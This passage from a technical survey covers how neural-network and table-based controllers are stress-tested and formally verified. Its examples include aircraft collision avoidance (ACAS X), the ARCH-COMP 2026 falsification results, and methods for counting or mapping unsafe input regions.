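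Uesato and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated humanoid and a simulated driving task. It found catastrophic failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes to hours rather than days. The approach depends on the final policy failing in roughly the same situations as its weaker predecessors, so their failures don't help find a new fault introduced by later training.

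### Adaptive stress testing

Many failures depend on a whole sequence of events, such as a gust of wind followed by a late turn. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for sequences that make the controller fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend.

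The goal is to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. At each step, the learner receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. If the run ends in failure, it also receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which here is the closest approach of the two aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely failure has the highest total.

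The Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as compiled software that hides its internal state. Lee and colleagues therefore let the learner choose only seeds, the numbers that set the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the program can return to any earlier moment by replaying them. It builds a tree of seed sequences by Monte Carlo tree search:

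1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, it follows the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N/n). Q is the average reward after that seed, N counts visits to this point, n counts uses of this seed, and c sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely used. From time to time it adds a new seed.
2. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point.
3. It plays out the rest of the encounter with random seeds.
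4. It uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.

Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 such iterations on each of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In 18 encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the starting positions favoured a conflict and the search chose the pilots' movements. A later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision rate of about 0.017 per cent in nearly six million random encounters.

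The search is valuable for the encounters it finds, several of which depended on timing. The simulated pilots take five seconds to respond to a first instruction, and in one encounter the aircraft crossed in altitude during those seconds. The aircraft told to climb therefore started climbing from below the other one. ACAS X reversed its advice, but because of the pilots' delay in responding, the reversal came too late.

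Other encounters were less realistic. In some, the pilots manoeuvred against the instruction before obeying it, which real pilots rarely do. The simulator allowed this because its pilots fly a random course until they respond. The "most likely" failure is therefore the one that is most likely under the tester's model of the disturbances, and an error in that model can make an implausible failure look important.

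Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version that runs two systems side by side and rewards encounters in which the new system fails but the old one does not. This is useful to a team that has just retrained a policy and wants to know what the retraining broke. It also helps separate policy failures from unavoidable ones, since the old system avoided failure in the same encounter.

Sitorus and colleagues extend stress testing to ships by training a learner to steer several other vessels towards the ship under test. The learner receives only part of the simulator's state, so it uses a neural network with a memory of earlier observations. The trained learner worked in different kinds of encounters and remained effective when they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version. A team could therefore reuse it after an update instead of starting the search again.

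### Searching for the boundary

Once a tester has one passing run and one failing run, the boundary between them is easy to find. Suppose the car passes at 15 m/s and fails at 20.1 m/s. A run halfway between, at 17.55 m/s, passes, so the boundary lies above that speed. Halving the interval nine times in this way places the boundary within 0.01 m/s of 20 m/s. This is more useful for a repair than the single crash at 20.1 m/s, because it shows the speed at which the two-second rule stops working.

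With several variables, the boundary is a curve or surface, and there may be more than one. Part-X, a method in the ARCH-COMP report, searches for these boundaries by dividing the space of tests into regions. It runs a few tests in each region and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin at untested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. If the predicted margins in a region are clearly positive or clearly negative, Part-X labels the region accordingly. Otherwise, it divides the region further and runs more tests there, so testing concentrates where the margin is close to zero.

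### Replacing simulator runs with a model

Some simulations take hours, so a search that needs hundreds of them is impractical. A surrogate, a fast approximate model of the system, can replace most of those runs. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, train a neural network on recorded runs to predict how the state changes, then fit a compact formula to the network. An optimiser uses the formula's exact derivatives to find the input with the worst robustness, and they try that input on the real simulator. The search ends if the system fails there too; otherwise, they add the run to the training data and repeat the process.

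The method was tested on a neural network that holds a magnet at a target height above a coil. The magnet must settle near the target within two seconds of drifting away from it. The method found a violation in all ten trials, using an average of three simulator runs. With a looser tolerance, it again succeeded in all ten, averaging 2.4 runs, while the best rival needed about 31 in one version of the task and 534 in the other. On a third requirement, the method succeeded in only six of ten trials within its budget of ten runs, while the same rival succeeded in all ten, averaging 165 and 192 runs in the two versions.

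These comparisons make the method look somewhat better than it is. Kötz and colleagues took the rivals' figures from the 2024 competition and let their own optimiser change the target height as often as every 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. The violations they found rely on these rapid changes, but the 2026 competition rules require at least three seconds between jumps in the free-input version of this task.

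Tsujio and colleagues instead use a model to rule out parts of the search. Their engine controller is a program with four branches, each with its own throttle formula. Over ten steps, it could follow more than a million (4¹⁰) sequences of branches. RampoNN computes the range of outputs each branch can produce and bounds the robustness of every run that begins with a given sequence. If the lower bound is positive, all those runs are safe, and RampoNN discards them together. An ordinary falsifier searches the remaining sequences.

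This only helps if the bounds are tight. RampoNN uses neural networks built from Bernstein polynomials, which are easier to bound than ReLU networks. For one large engine model, the bounding box had about 20 times the volume of the range seen in sampling, compared with nearly 19,000 times for a ReLU network of similar size. (The paper's text gives the smaller excess as 19 per cent, but its table gives 1,901 per cent.) With ReLU networks, the program could discard almost nothing and timed out after three hours without finding a violation. RampoNN found more violations than any alternative and was the only one to find those deep in the ten-step engine search.

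### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems, compares falsifiers on a shared set of simulated systems. Eight tools took part in 2026. Each had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulator runs per trial. The organisers also report results for uniform random testing. The table covers tasks with a fixed form of input. It gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of runs in those trials in brackets.

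| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 7 (52) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000, vehicle speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| A rule on the gaps in a line of five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (52) | 10 (5) | 7 (251) |

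CRLFal trains a reinforcement learner during the search and rewards it at each step for bringing the system closer to a violation. GLLMPro prompts a language model, GPT-5, with the requirement, the signal names and the results so far, and uses it to propose inputs.

The first row shows that random testing can be misleading when its inputs are distributed differently from those in real use. None of 15,000 random runs broke the speed limit, because that takes a wide-open throttle and almost no braking throughout the run, and independent random settings rarely produce that combination. A driver can produce it by holding down one pedal. GLLMPro broke the limit on its first run in every trial, presumably because the language model could infer what to do from the signal names "throttle" and "brake". It did worse than random testing on the gaps between cars, where the names are less informative.

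Khandait and colleagues name no winner. Some teams tuned their tools for each requirement, and not every tool could handle every task. A directed search can also waste tests in the wrong place. On the third requirement, random testing succeeded in all ten trials, while ARIsTEO, one of the other tools, succeeded in four.

### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of their 100 encounters. They say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. The same uncertainty applies to the 2026 competition's steam condenser, which is controlled by a recurrent neural network, because no tool that tried it found a violation.

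A long unsuccessful search does not even support the statistical bound that clean random runs do, because each run depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a cautious descent starts at 8 m/s and takes 1,500 small steps towards a standstill. Every run is clean, so the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.2 per cent, although the true rate for uniformly drawn speeds is 0.5 per cent.

Part-X is meant to fill this gap by using its statistical model to bound the share of tests that fail, but the competition results give reason for caution about these bounds. For one requirement on the five cars, its 95 per cent bounds were both zero, although CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight trials out of ten. For another, both bounds were again zero, even though Part-X itself had found violations in all ten trials with the fixed form of input. Random testing found violations in six trials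 out of ten on that task, which suggests that roughly one random run in 1,600 fails. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds without analysing them in depth.

Defenders of falsification reply that developers need counterexamples more than certificates. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), some of them engineers at Toyota, argue in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* that many industrial designs are too complex to verify as whole systems. They offer falsification as a practical way to test and debug these designs. A counterexample is a run that an engineer can replay, study and use to check a repair.

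In an example from Tsujio and colleagues, the first version of an engine controller used a single throttle formula, and in 40 seconds RampoNN found a run that broke the safety limit. The developer added a safety mode that takes over above 80 mph. This fixed the original failure, but in about a minute RampoNN found another, in which the controller spent five steps in normal mode and five in safety mode. The repair had created a threshold failure at the switch between the two modes. The developer then rewrote the switching logic with four branches, and a 17-minute search found no violation. RampoNN had proved most of the remaining behaviour safe within its model, but it left a few sequences undecided, and the only evidence that those were safe was that the falsifier had found no violation.

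## Aircraft collision avoidance: one controller, simulated and verified

ACAS X, the system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested, allows a closer comparison of testing and proof because researchers have both simulated it in millions of encounters and analysed it formally. This family of controllers includes ACAS Xa, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft that can also order turns. Each protects the aircraft carrying it (the "own aircraft") from another (the "intruder"). Studies of ACAS X usually count near mid-air collisions, in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as collisions.

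### Advice from a table of scores

Airliners currently carry an older system, TCAS. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its logic as a large set of if-then rules applied to straight-line projections of the two flight paths. Changing one rule can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

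The designers of ACAS X specified penalties instead of rules. They modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for issuing an advisory (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, 2016). Dynamic programming then scores every possible advisory at each point on a grid of states. In flight, the system estimates the scores for the current state from nearby grid points and issues the advisory with the highest score.

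These scores are expected returns, not worst-case margins. The small penalty keeps the system from alerting pilots constantly, but it also means the highest-scoring advice may be slightly riskier in exchange for fewer alerts. A table can therefore be optimal under its own model and still contain advice that leads to a collision.

### Forty-five networks in place of one table

The ACAS Xu table for turns has seven state variables: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The full table needs hundreds of gigabytes. After the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, it still had 120 million grid points and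 needed over 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. The two best scores are often close, so a network with small errors can still rank the wrong advisory first. They therefore penalised errors more heavily when the network underrated the best advisory or overrated any other. With this change, the network kept 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74 per cent under an ordinary squared-error penalty.

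The network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. To speed it up, the researchers divided the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each. Only one of these networks runs for any given state, which made the set slightly faster than the table.

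In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the first set of small networks had 25 per cent more collisions than the table. Julian and colleagues found that the table's scores jumped sharply in places, that the networks reproduced these jumps badly, and that the training ignored adjustments the real system makes to the scores in flight. After they addressed both problems, the collision rates were almost equal, at 1.451 per 10,000 encounters for the networks and 1.472 for the table. They cautioned that even millions of simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and suggested formal verification as the next step.

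### Proofs about a single advisory

The networks became a standard test for open-loop verification. Researchers first used Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, to check ten properties, one of which requires a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A tool competition still uses these properties, checking four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 problems, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, because exact network verification is computationally hard. The 2026 competition limited each problem to 116 seconds.

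The aircraft can collide even if every property holds, just as the car passes its open-loop check and still hits the wall at 20.1 m/s. A proof that the network orders a turn does not show that the turn is in the right direction or early enough. The system also chooses a new advisory every second, and each advisory changes the state from which it chooses the next.

### Working backwards from a collision

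Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, an own aircraft that obeys every advisory exactly and immediately, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. A real system must cope with much worse conditions, so a collision under these favourable assumptions is strong evidence of a fault.

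Their method rounds the state before passing it to the network. All states in the same small cell then get the same advisory, so a single run of the network settles the whole cell. This avoids any analysis of the network's internal structure, and the method works for networks of any size or type. It starts from the collisions because they occupy a far smaller set than the possible starting states:

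1. Divide all collision states into cells. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 4 cells for position, 11 for the own aircraft's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. Each combination needs checking for five previous advisories, and for aircraft that stay at the same altitude or change altitude relative to each other. This gives 1,267,200 cases.
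2. For each case, run the motion backwards by one second under the previous advisory. For a fixed turn rate the motion is linear, so the set of earlier states can be computed exactly, with no over-approximation.
3. Find every rounded cell that overlaps this earlier set, and run the network on it. Keep the cells where the network really gives the advisory assumed in step 2, and discard the rest.
4. If a remaining cell has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it is a valid start, and the rounded controller can reach a collision from it. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the remaining cells.
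5. If no earlier states remain in any case, the rounded controller is safe.

When the method finds a path to a collision, Bak and Tran replay it from its starting point with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the method halves one of the rounding steps and repeats the analysis. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a real counterexample or a proof that the rounded controller is safe.

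### The collisions it found

Over the full operating range, the method usually found a real collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

In one case, the own aircraft flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The system orders a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft are only 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or an instruction not to turn. From the published starting state, the existing advisories could also have kept the aircraft farther apart. Turning at 3 degrees per second, the own aircraft flies a circle with a radius of about 2,700 feet. If it had started circling in either direction at the first advisory, it would have stayed at least 2,500 feet from the intruder's path.

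Another case is more worrying because the system itself causes the collision. A fast intruder approaches from behind, and the own aircraft is already moving clear of its path. If the own aircraft flew straight, the two would stay more than 4,000 feet apart. Instead, the system commands a series of right turns that bring it back into the intruder's path. The usual measure of success compares the number of collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that this measure can hide such cases, because a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few still scores well.

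A third case looks like a threshold failure. The intruder flies at only 390 ft/s, and the run lasts 159 seconds. Less than 20 seconds before the end, the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the own aircraft, and its value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The physical situation barely changes, but the network's input moves from one end of its range to the other, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision.

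### The restricted proof

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, faster than airliners cruise. With positions rounded to 250 feet and speeds to 50 ft/s, they then proved the rounded controller safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases.

The proof does not cover the original networks, which may give different advice from the rounded version. The paper suggests deploying the rounded controller instead as a route to certification, which usually reduces performance slightly. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 ft/s cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could collide between checks. Enlarging the sets in the analysis could close this gap.

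Working backwards took much less computing time than an earlier forward analysis by Julian and Kochenderfer, which used 227 processor-hours to prove a simpler horizontal system safe at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds, or at most about two processor-hours on their server. However, the forward method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots.

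### Comparison with random simulation

Bak and Tran also tested the original networks by random simulation under the same favourable assumptions, with starting states drawn uniformly from the operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in level flight, and another 100 batches with the aircraft changing altitude relative to each other.

| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
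| Average collisions per batch of 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Average own-aircraft speed in these collisions (ft/s) | 133.4 | 175.4 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a sampled collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Own-aircraft speed in a collision found by backward analysis (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

In level flight, one batch is enough to show that the controller can fail. When altitude changes, a collision also requires the aircraft to be at the same altitude just as they meet, which happened in only about seven of 150 million runs. A tester who ran a single batch would have had a 93 per cent chance of seeing no collision. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of two in a million on the failure rate. That bound would have been correct, since the actual rate is about one in 21 million, but it would not have shown where the failures were.

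So few of the collisions involve a fast own aircraft that random sampling has little chance of finding one. The level-flight runs produced about 1,707 collisions. Wilks's formula gives 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.8 per cent of all such collisions involve an own aircraft slower than the fastest in those sampled collisions. The backward analysis found its 881.6 ft/s case among the remaining 0.2 per cent or less. A directed search for high-speed collisions might also have found it, but the comparison covers only uniform sampling.

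The paper's figures for intruder speed are less reliable. The text describes the level-flight collisions as mostly involving slow intruders and fast own aircraft, but the averages show the opposite, with intruders at 997.8 ft/s and own aircraft at 133.4 ft/s. It also compares the 390.1 ft/s intruder found by backward analysis with a sampled minimum of 927.6 ft/s, presented as a level-flight figure. That minimum is inconsistent with the other level-flight figures, because speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 ft/s with an average of 997.8 could have a standard deviation of at most about 119, and the paper gives 147.5. The minimum probably comes from the runs with changing altitude, in which case the comparison mixes the two sets.

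Both sets of runs had far fewer collisions than the simulations by Julian and colleagues, in which about one encounter in 7,000 ended in a collision. Those encounters came from a model of real flights and included sensor noise, so a collision could result from the noise rather than the controller. Without noise, any collision must result from a fault in the controller.

### A proof about the original table

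A network that copied the table perfectly would also copy its faults. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues looked for such faults in a development version of the ACAS Xa table. The table is too large to verify directly, so they first worked out when each advisory is safe, without reference to the table, and then compared the table's advisories with those conditions.

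Suppose the own aircraft must climb at a rate of at least c. In the simplest model, the pilot responds at once and accelerates upwards at a or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. If it starts with vertical speed v below c, its height gain after t seconds is at least

vt + at²/2 while it is still accelerating, and ct − (c − v)²/(2a) after that.

The advisory is safe for an intruder at or above the own aircraft's starting height if this minimum path is more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally. For example, suppose two aircraft in level flight at the same altitude are approaching head-on at a combined 800 ft/s. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 ft/s, and the own aircraft accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity until it reaches that rate. It needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the advisory is safe if the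 intruder is more than about 4,940 feet away.

This definition is slow to check at billions of grid points because "at every moment" covers infinitely many instants. Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote each safe region in a second form, as a list of cases bounded by straight lines and parabolas, much like the car's value function. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions (hybrid systems), to prove that the two forms are equivalent. They also proved that no collision occurs if every advisory satisfies the condition when the system issues it. This proof covers continuous time and any number of advisories, and a second version allows for a delay before the pilot responds. The proofs hold only if both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course and the intruder holds its vertical speed.

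They then checked the table at 648,591,384,375 grid points. They counted a counterexample only where the table's advice failed the condition and another advisory would have passed, which is close to the definition of a policy failure. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3 per cent of the points were counterexamples. The other 97.7 per cent included points where no advisory passed, so not all of them were safe. In their 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues report a similar number of counterexamples, about 15 billion, but say that this check covers only the 196 billion points with no advisory already in force, which makes the share closer to 8 per cent.

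One counterexample begins with the own aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and an intruder 1,200 feet above it descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft/s. Without an advisory, they pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally, and have over 700 feet of vertical separation by the time they meet. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys, the own aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and the intruder descends to that height just as the two meet. Jeannin and colleagues traced much of the problem to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers then began improving.

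Simulation found the same kind of fault. The 2016 paper describes a similar encounter in which "do not climb" leads to a collision, and Jeannin and colleagues note that the ACAS X team had independently discovered this behaviour by testing.

Most counterexamples are less serious. The condition requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. When Jeannin and colleagues ran a large number of the counterexamples in the full system, it resolved many with later advisories. They therefore proved a second condition that allows for one later correction. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. Not all of these lead to collisions, because both conditions reject some safe advice.

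The comparison also left out states between grid points, where ACAS Xa interpolates the scores. An advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points can still score best between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

The same limits apply to recent work on compression. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) pair a network with a small lookup table of every grid point where it gives the wrong advice, so the combination reproduces the original table exactly at all grid points. For HCAS, an open-source system modelled on an early horizontal version of ACAS X, the combination takes up almost a thousand times less space than the original table. Matching the original table guarantees safety only where that table is itself safe.

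### Joining the proof to a network

The condition for a safe advisory depends only on the current state and the advice, so it can also be checked as an open-loop property of a network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) did this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* using VerSAILLE, the method outlined earlier, and relied on the existing proof to cover the aircraft's motion. Unlike the backward analysis, this approach covers the unrounded network and continuous time.

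The safe regions have curved edges, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace the curves with conservative straight segments and run an ordinary verifier. This approximation can produce false counterexamples, so they check each one against the original curves. The exact check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear in the region around the counterexample.

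They tested networks for VCAS, the vertical counterpart of HCAS, against an intruder in level flight. VCAS uses a separate network for each previous advisory. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The first needed the exact check because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms. The other six failed. For each of these, the program took 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list every region of states where the network violates the condition, and it found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. In one case, the advisory changes from climb to descend, and the aircraft collide six seconds later.

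These results do not cover "clear of conflict", the most common advice in ordinary flight. They again use the cautious condition that assumes the pilot follows each advisory for ever, so some states in the listed regions may not lead to a collision. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in random wind. It performed very well in tests, but the verifier showed it was unsafe in large parts of the state space. It was vulnerable to particular sequences of gusts, which random wind rarely produces.

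### How rarely a run reaches a critical decision

Safety often depends on decisions in a small set of states that most runs never enter. Genin, Papusha and colleagues measured this in a simplified encounter in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. Two aircraft fly towards each other at equal speeds, and each chooses its vertical acceleration. One, the intruder, tries to hit the other, called the own aircraft. A small neural network controls the own aircraft and is trained by reinforcement learning to avoid the intruder while keeping altitude changes small. The own aircraft can accelerate a third harder than the intruder.

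The analysis divides the states into 23.2 million cells, based on relative altitude, relative vertical speed and the time until the aircraft are close enough to collide. In most cells, the next action does not determine the outcome, because either every action leaves the controlled aircraft able to escape or none guarantees it. In about 185,000 critical cells, or 0.8 per cent, the right action keeps escape possible but the wrong one may not. The solver needs to check only these cells, since a network that chooses correctly in all of them avoids every avoidable collision.

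The network was provably safe in 21,400 of the 185,000 critical cells, about 12 per cent. The solver found a counterexample in more than 90 per cent of the others. The analysis assumes an intruder that exploits every mistake, so a counterexample does not mean that an ordinary encounter would end in a collision. Only 9.9 per cent of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell, and the rest provide no evidence about the network's choices there. Testers would learn far more per run about those choices by starting encounters inside the critical cells.

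## Measuring and mapping the unsafe region

A verifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" gives the same result for a network that fails in a small part of its input range and one that fails in half of it. Genin and colleagues' critical cells were more informative because they showed where the network had to choose correctly and how often it did not. With a complete map of the unsafe states, an engineer could retrain the policy on those states or switch to a backup controller in them. The total volume of those states would also help the engineer choose between two controllers that both fail verification.

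### Exact counting by repeated halving

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define a network's violation rate as the share of its allowed inputs for which the output breaks a given requirement. This is an open-loop measure. Their exact algorithm starts with a box that contains all the allowed inputs and runs a solver on it twice:

1. The solver looks for an input that violates the requirement. If none exists, the whole box is safe.
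2. The solver looks for an input that satisfies the requirement. If none exists, the whole box is unsafe.

If the solver finds both safe and unsafe inputs in a box, the program cuts the box in half and repeats the procedure on each half. The violation rate is the total size of the unsafe boxes divided by the size of the original box. In a small example with two inputs between 0 and 1, each rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs violate the requirement, a rate of 87.7 per cent.

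The same procedure works on the car's margin from 60 m. The first box, from 0 to 20.1 m/s, contains both safe and unsafe speeds. The lower half is safe, so the program cuts the upper half again. After eight cuts, about the top 0.08 m/s is wholly unsafe, and one piece of the same width, around 20 m/s, is still mixed. The unsafe share is therefore between 0.39 and 0.78 per cent, and further cuts narrow this range towards the true value of 0.50 per cent.

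Almost all the computation goes into boxes that cross the boundary of the unsafe region. In the car example, each round has only one such box because only the car's speed varies. With two variables, the boundary is a curve, so more boxes cross it as the boxes get smaller, and each one requires two solver runs. Counting every violation is also harder than finding one.

For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues offer CountingProVe, a program that estimates the number of violating inputs. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the box at their median so that each part holds about half the violations, and keeps one part at random. It repeats this until it can count the violations in the remaining box exactly within a time limit, then multiplies that count by 2^s, where s is the number of cuts. The random choice makes this estimate correct on average even if the cuts are uneven, but any one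 estimate may be far too high. The program therefore divides each estimate by 2^β, where β is a chosen safety factor, and reports the smallest of t repetitions as a lower bound.

Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average. Here it implies that the reported bound is too high with probability at most 2^(−βt), or about one in a thousand for β = 1 and t = 10 repetitions.

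### Samples in place of proofs

CountingProVe estimates the size of the unsafe region without mapping it. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, a program designed to produce a map quickly. It keeps the repeated splitting but replaces both solver runs with random samples, evaluating the network at 3,500 random inputs in each box. If the output must not be negative, the program labels a box "safe" when the smallest sampled output is zero or above, and "unsafe" when the largest is negative. Otherwise it splits the box. It stops after 18 rounds and leaves any undecided boxes out of the safe set.

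Unlike an over-approximation, the sampled range is never wider than the true one, so ε-ProVe can miss violations.

The choice of cut affects how compact the map is. The most effective rule the researchers tried was to cut at the input variable and position that best separate the safe samples from the violating ones. On one ACAS Xu network, this rule gave 2,462 safe boxes, while splitting along a randomly chosen variable gave 22,853.

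The table compares the safe share found by ε-ProVe with an exact count or, where exact counting was infeasible, with an estimate from a million random samples.

| Network | Inputs | ε-ProVe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.50% in 0.4 s | 79.1% by exact count in 234 min |
| Second small test network | 2 | 43.69% in 0.3 s | 44.46% by exact count in 196 min |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.72% in 60.6 s | 67.59% by sampling in 0.6 s |
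| ACAS Xu, one property | 5 | 97.47% in 26.9 s | 99.25% by sampling in 0.6 s |

On the first network, ε-ProVe was about 35,000 times as fast as the exact count, and its result was within 0.6 percentage points of the exact one. Plain sampling is faster still (last two rows) and is enough if the tester needs only the share, but it does not divide the input space into safe and unsafe regions.

The map is also less precise about rare violations than it appears. On the ACAS Xu network, about 0.75 per cent of inputs violate the property, but ε-ProVe leaves 2.53 per cent outside its safe boxes, so more than two thirds of the inputs it leaves out are safe.

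Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much of the safe area the program recovers. Their theorem applies only if the share of violations allowed in a safe box, 0.5 per cent here, is smaller than the smallest box's share of the input space. After 18 halvings, a box holds about 0.0004 per cent of the space, so the theorem does not cover these experiments. The evidence that the maps are nearly complete comes instead from the comparisons in the table.

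### What "safe" means for a thin failure

The safety guarantee applies to all the boxes called safe at once. With 99.9 per cent confidence, at most 0.5 per cent of each box violates the requirement. This follows from Wilks's result. If more than 0.5 per cent of a box is unsafe, the probability that 3,500 samples from it all meet the requirement is at most 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Even if the program examined 40,000 such boxes, it would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of calling any of them safe.

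The researchers checked one map by running an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had called safe. The counter found no violations in 250 of them and violation rates of 0.031 and 0.049 per cent in the other two. The paper gives the permitted rate as 0.05 per cent, but its settings allow 0.5 per cent. Neither of the two boxes had a side longer than 0.006, in an input range of 0 to 1. ε-ProVe makes boxes that small only after repeatedly finding safe and unsafe samples close together, so the missed violations probably lay along the edge of the unsafe region.

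A failing region at the boundary can be small enough to fit within the guarantee's allowance. The car's failing band makes up 0.498 per cent of its speed range, so the guarantee would still hold if ε-ProVe labelled the entire range safe. In practice this is very unlikely, because about 17 of 3,500 random speeds would fall in the failing band, and the program would then start splitting the range.

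Now suppose the operating range ends at 20.001 m/s. The failing band is only 0.001 m/s wide, and 3,500 samples miss it 84 per cent of the time. When they do, the program never starts splitting and reports a single box that is 100 per cent safe. A tester can reduce this risk by dividing the range into 20 equal boxes in advance. The failing band then fills about 0.1 per cent of the top box, and 3,500 samples from that box miss it only 3 per cent of the time.

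With many inputs, the unsafe part of a "safe" box can be wide in every dimension. In a box with 22 inputs, as in the navigation network, a block that spans 78 per cent of each input's range fills less than 0.5 per cent of the volume. Every state in that block could be unsafe without violating the guarantee.

How much these errors matter depends on the map's use. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) uses the unsafe regions to build a safety filter for a robot. According to the paper, it is acceptable that the map may mark some safe areas as unsafe, because only marking unsafe areas as safe compromises safety. Such a filter should therefore treat undecided boxes as unsafe too.

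*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses the map as a source of training data. Yang and colleagues' solver found counterexamples to a certificate one at a time. The newer method approximates whole regions where the certificate is likely to violate its conditions, then draws many counterexamples from them for retraining. Omissions from the map matter less in this use, provided that a sound check follows.

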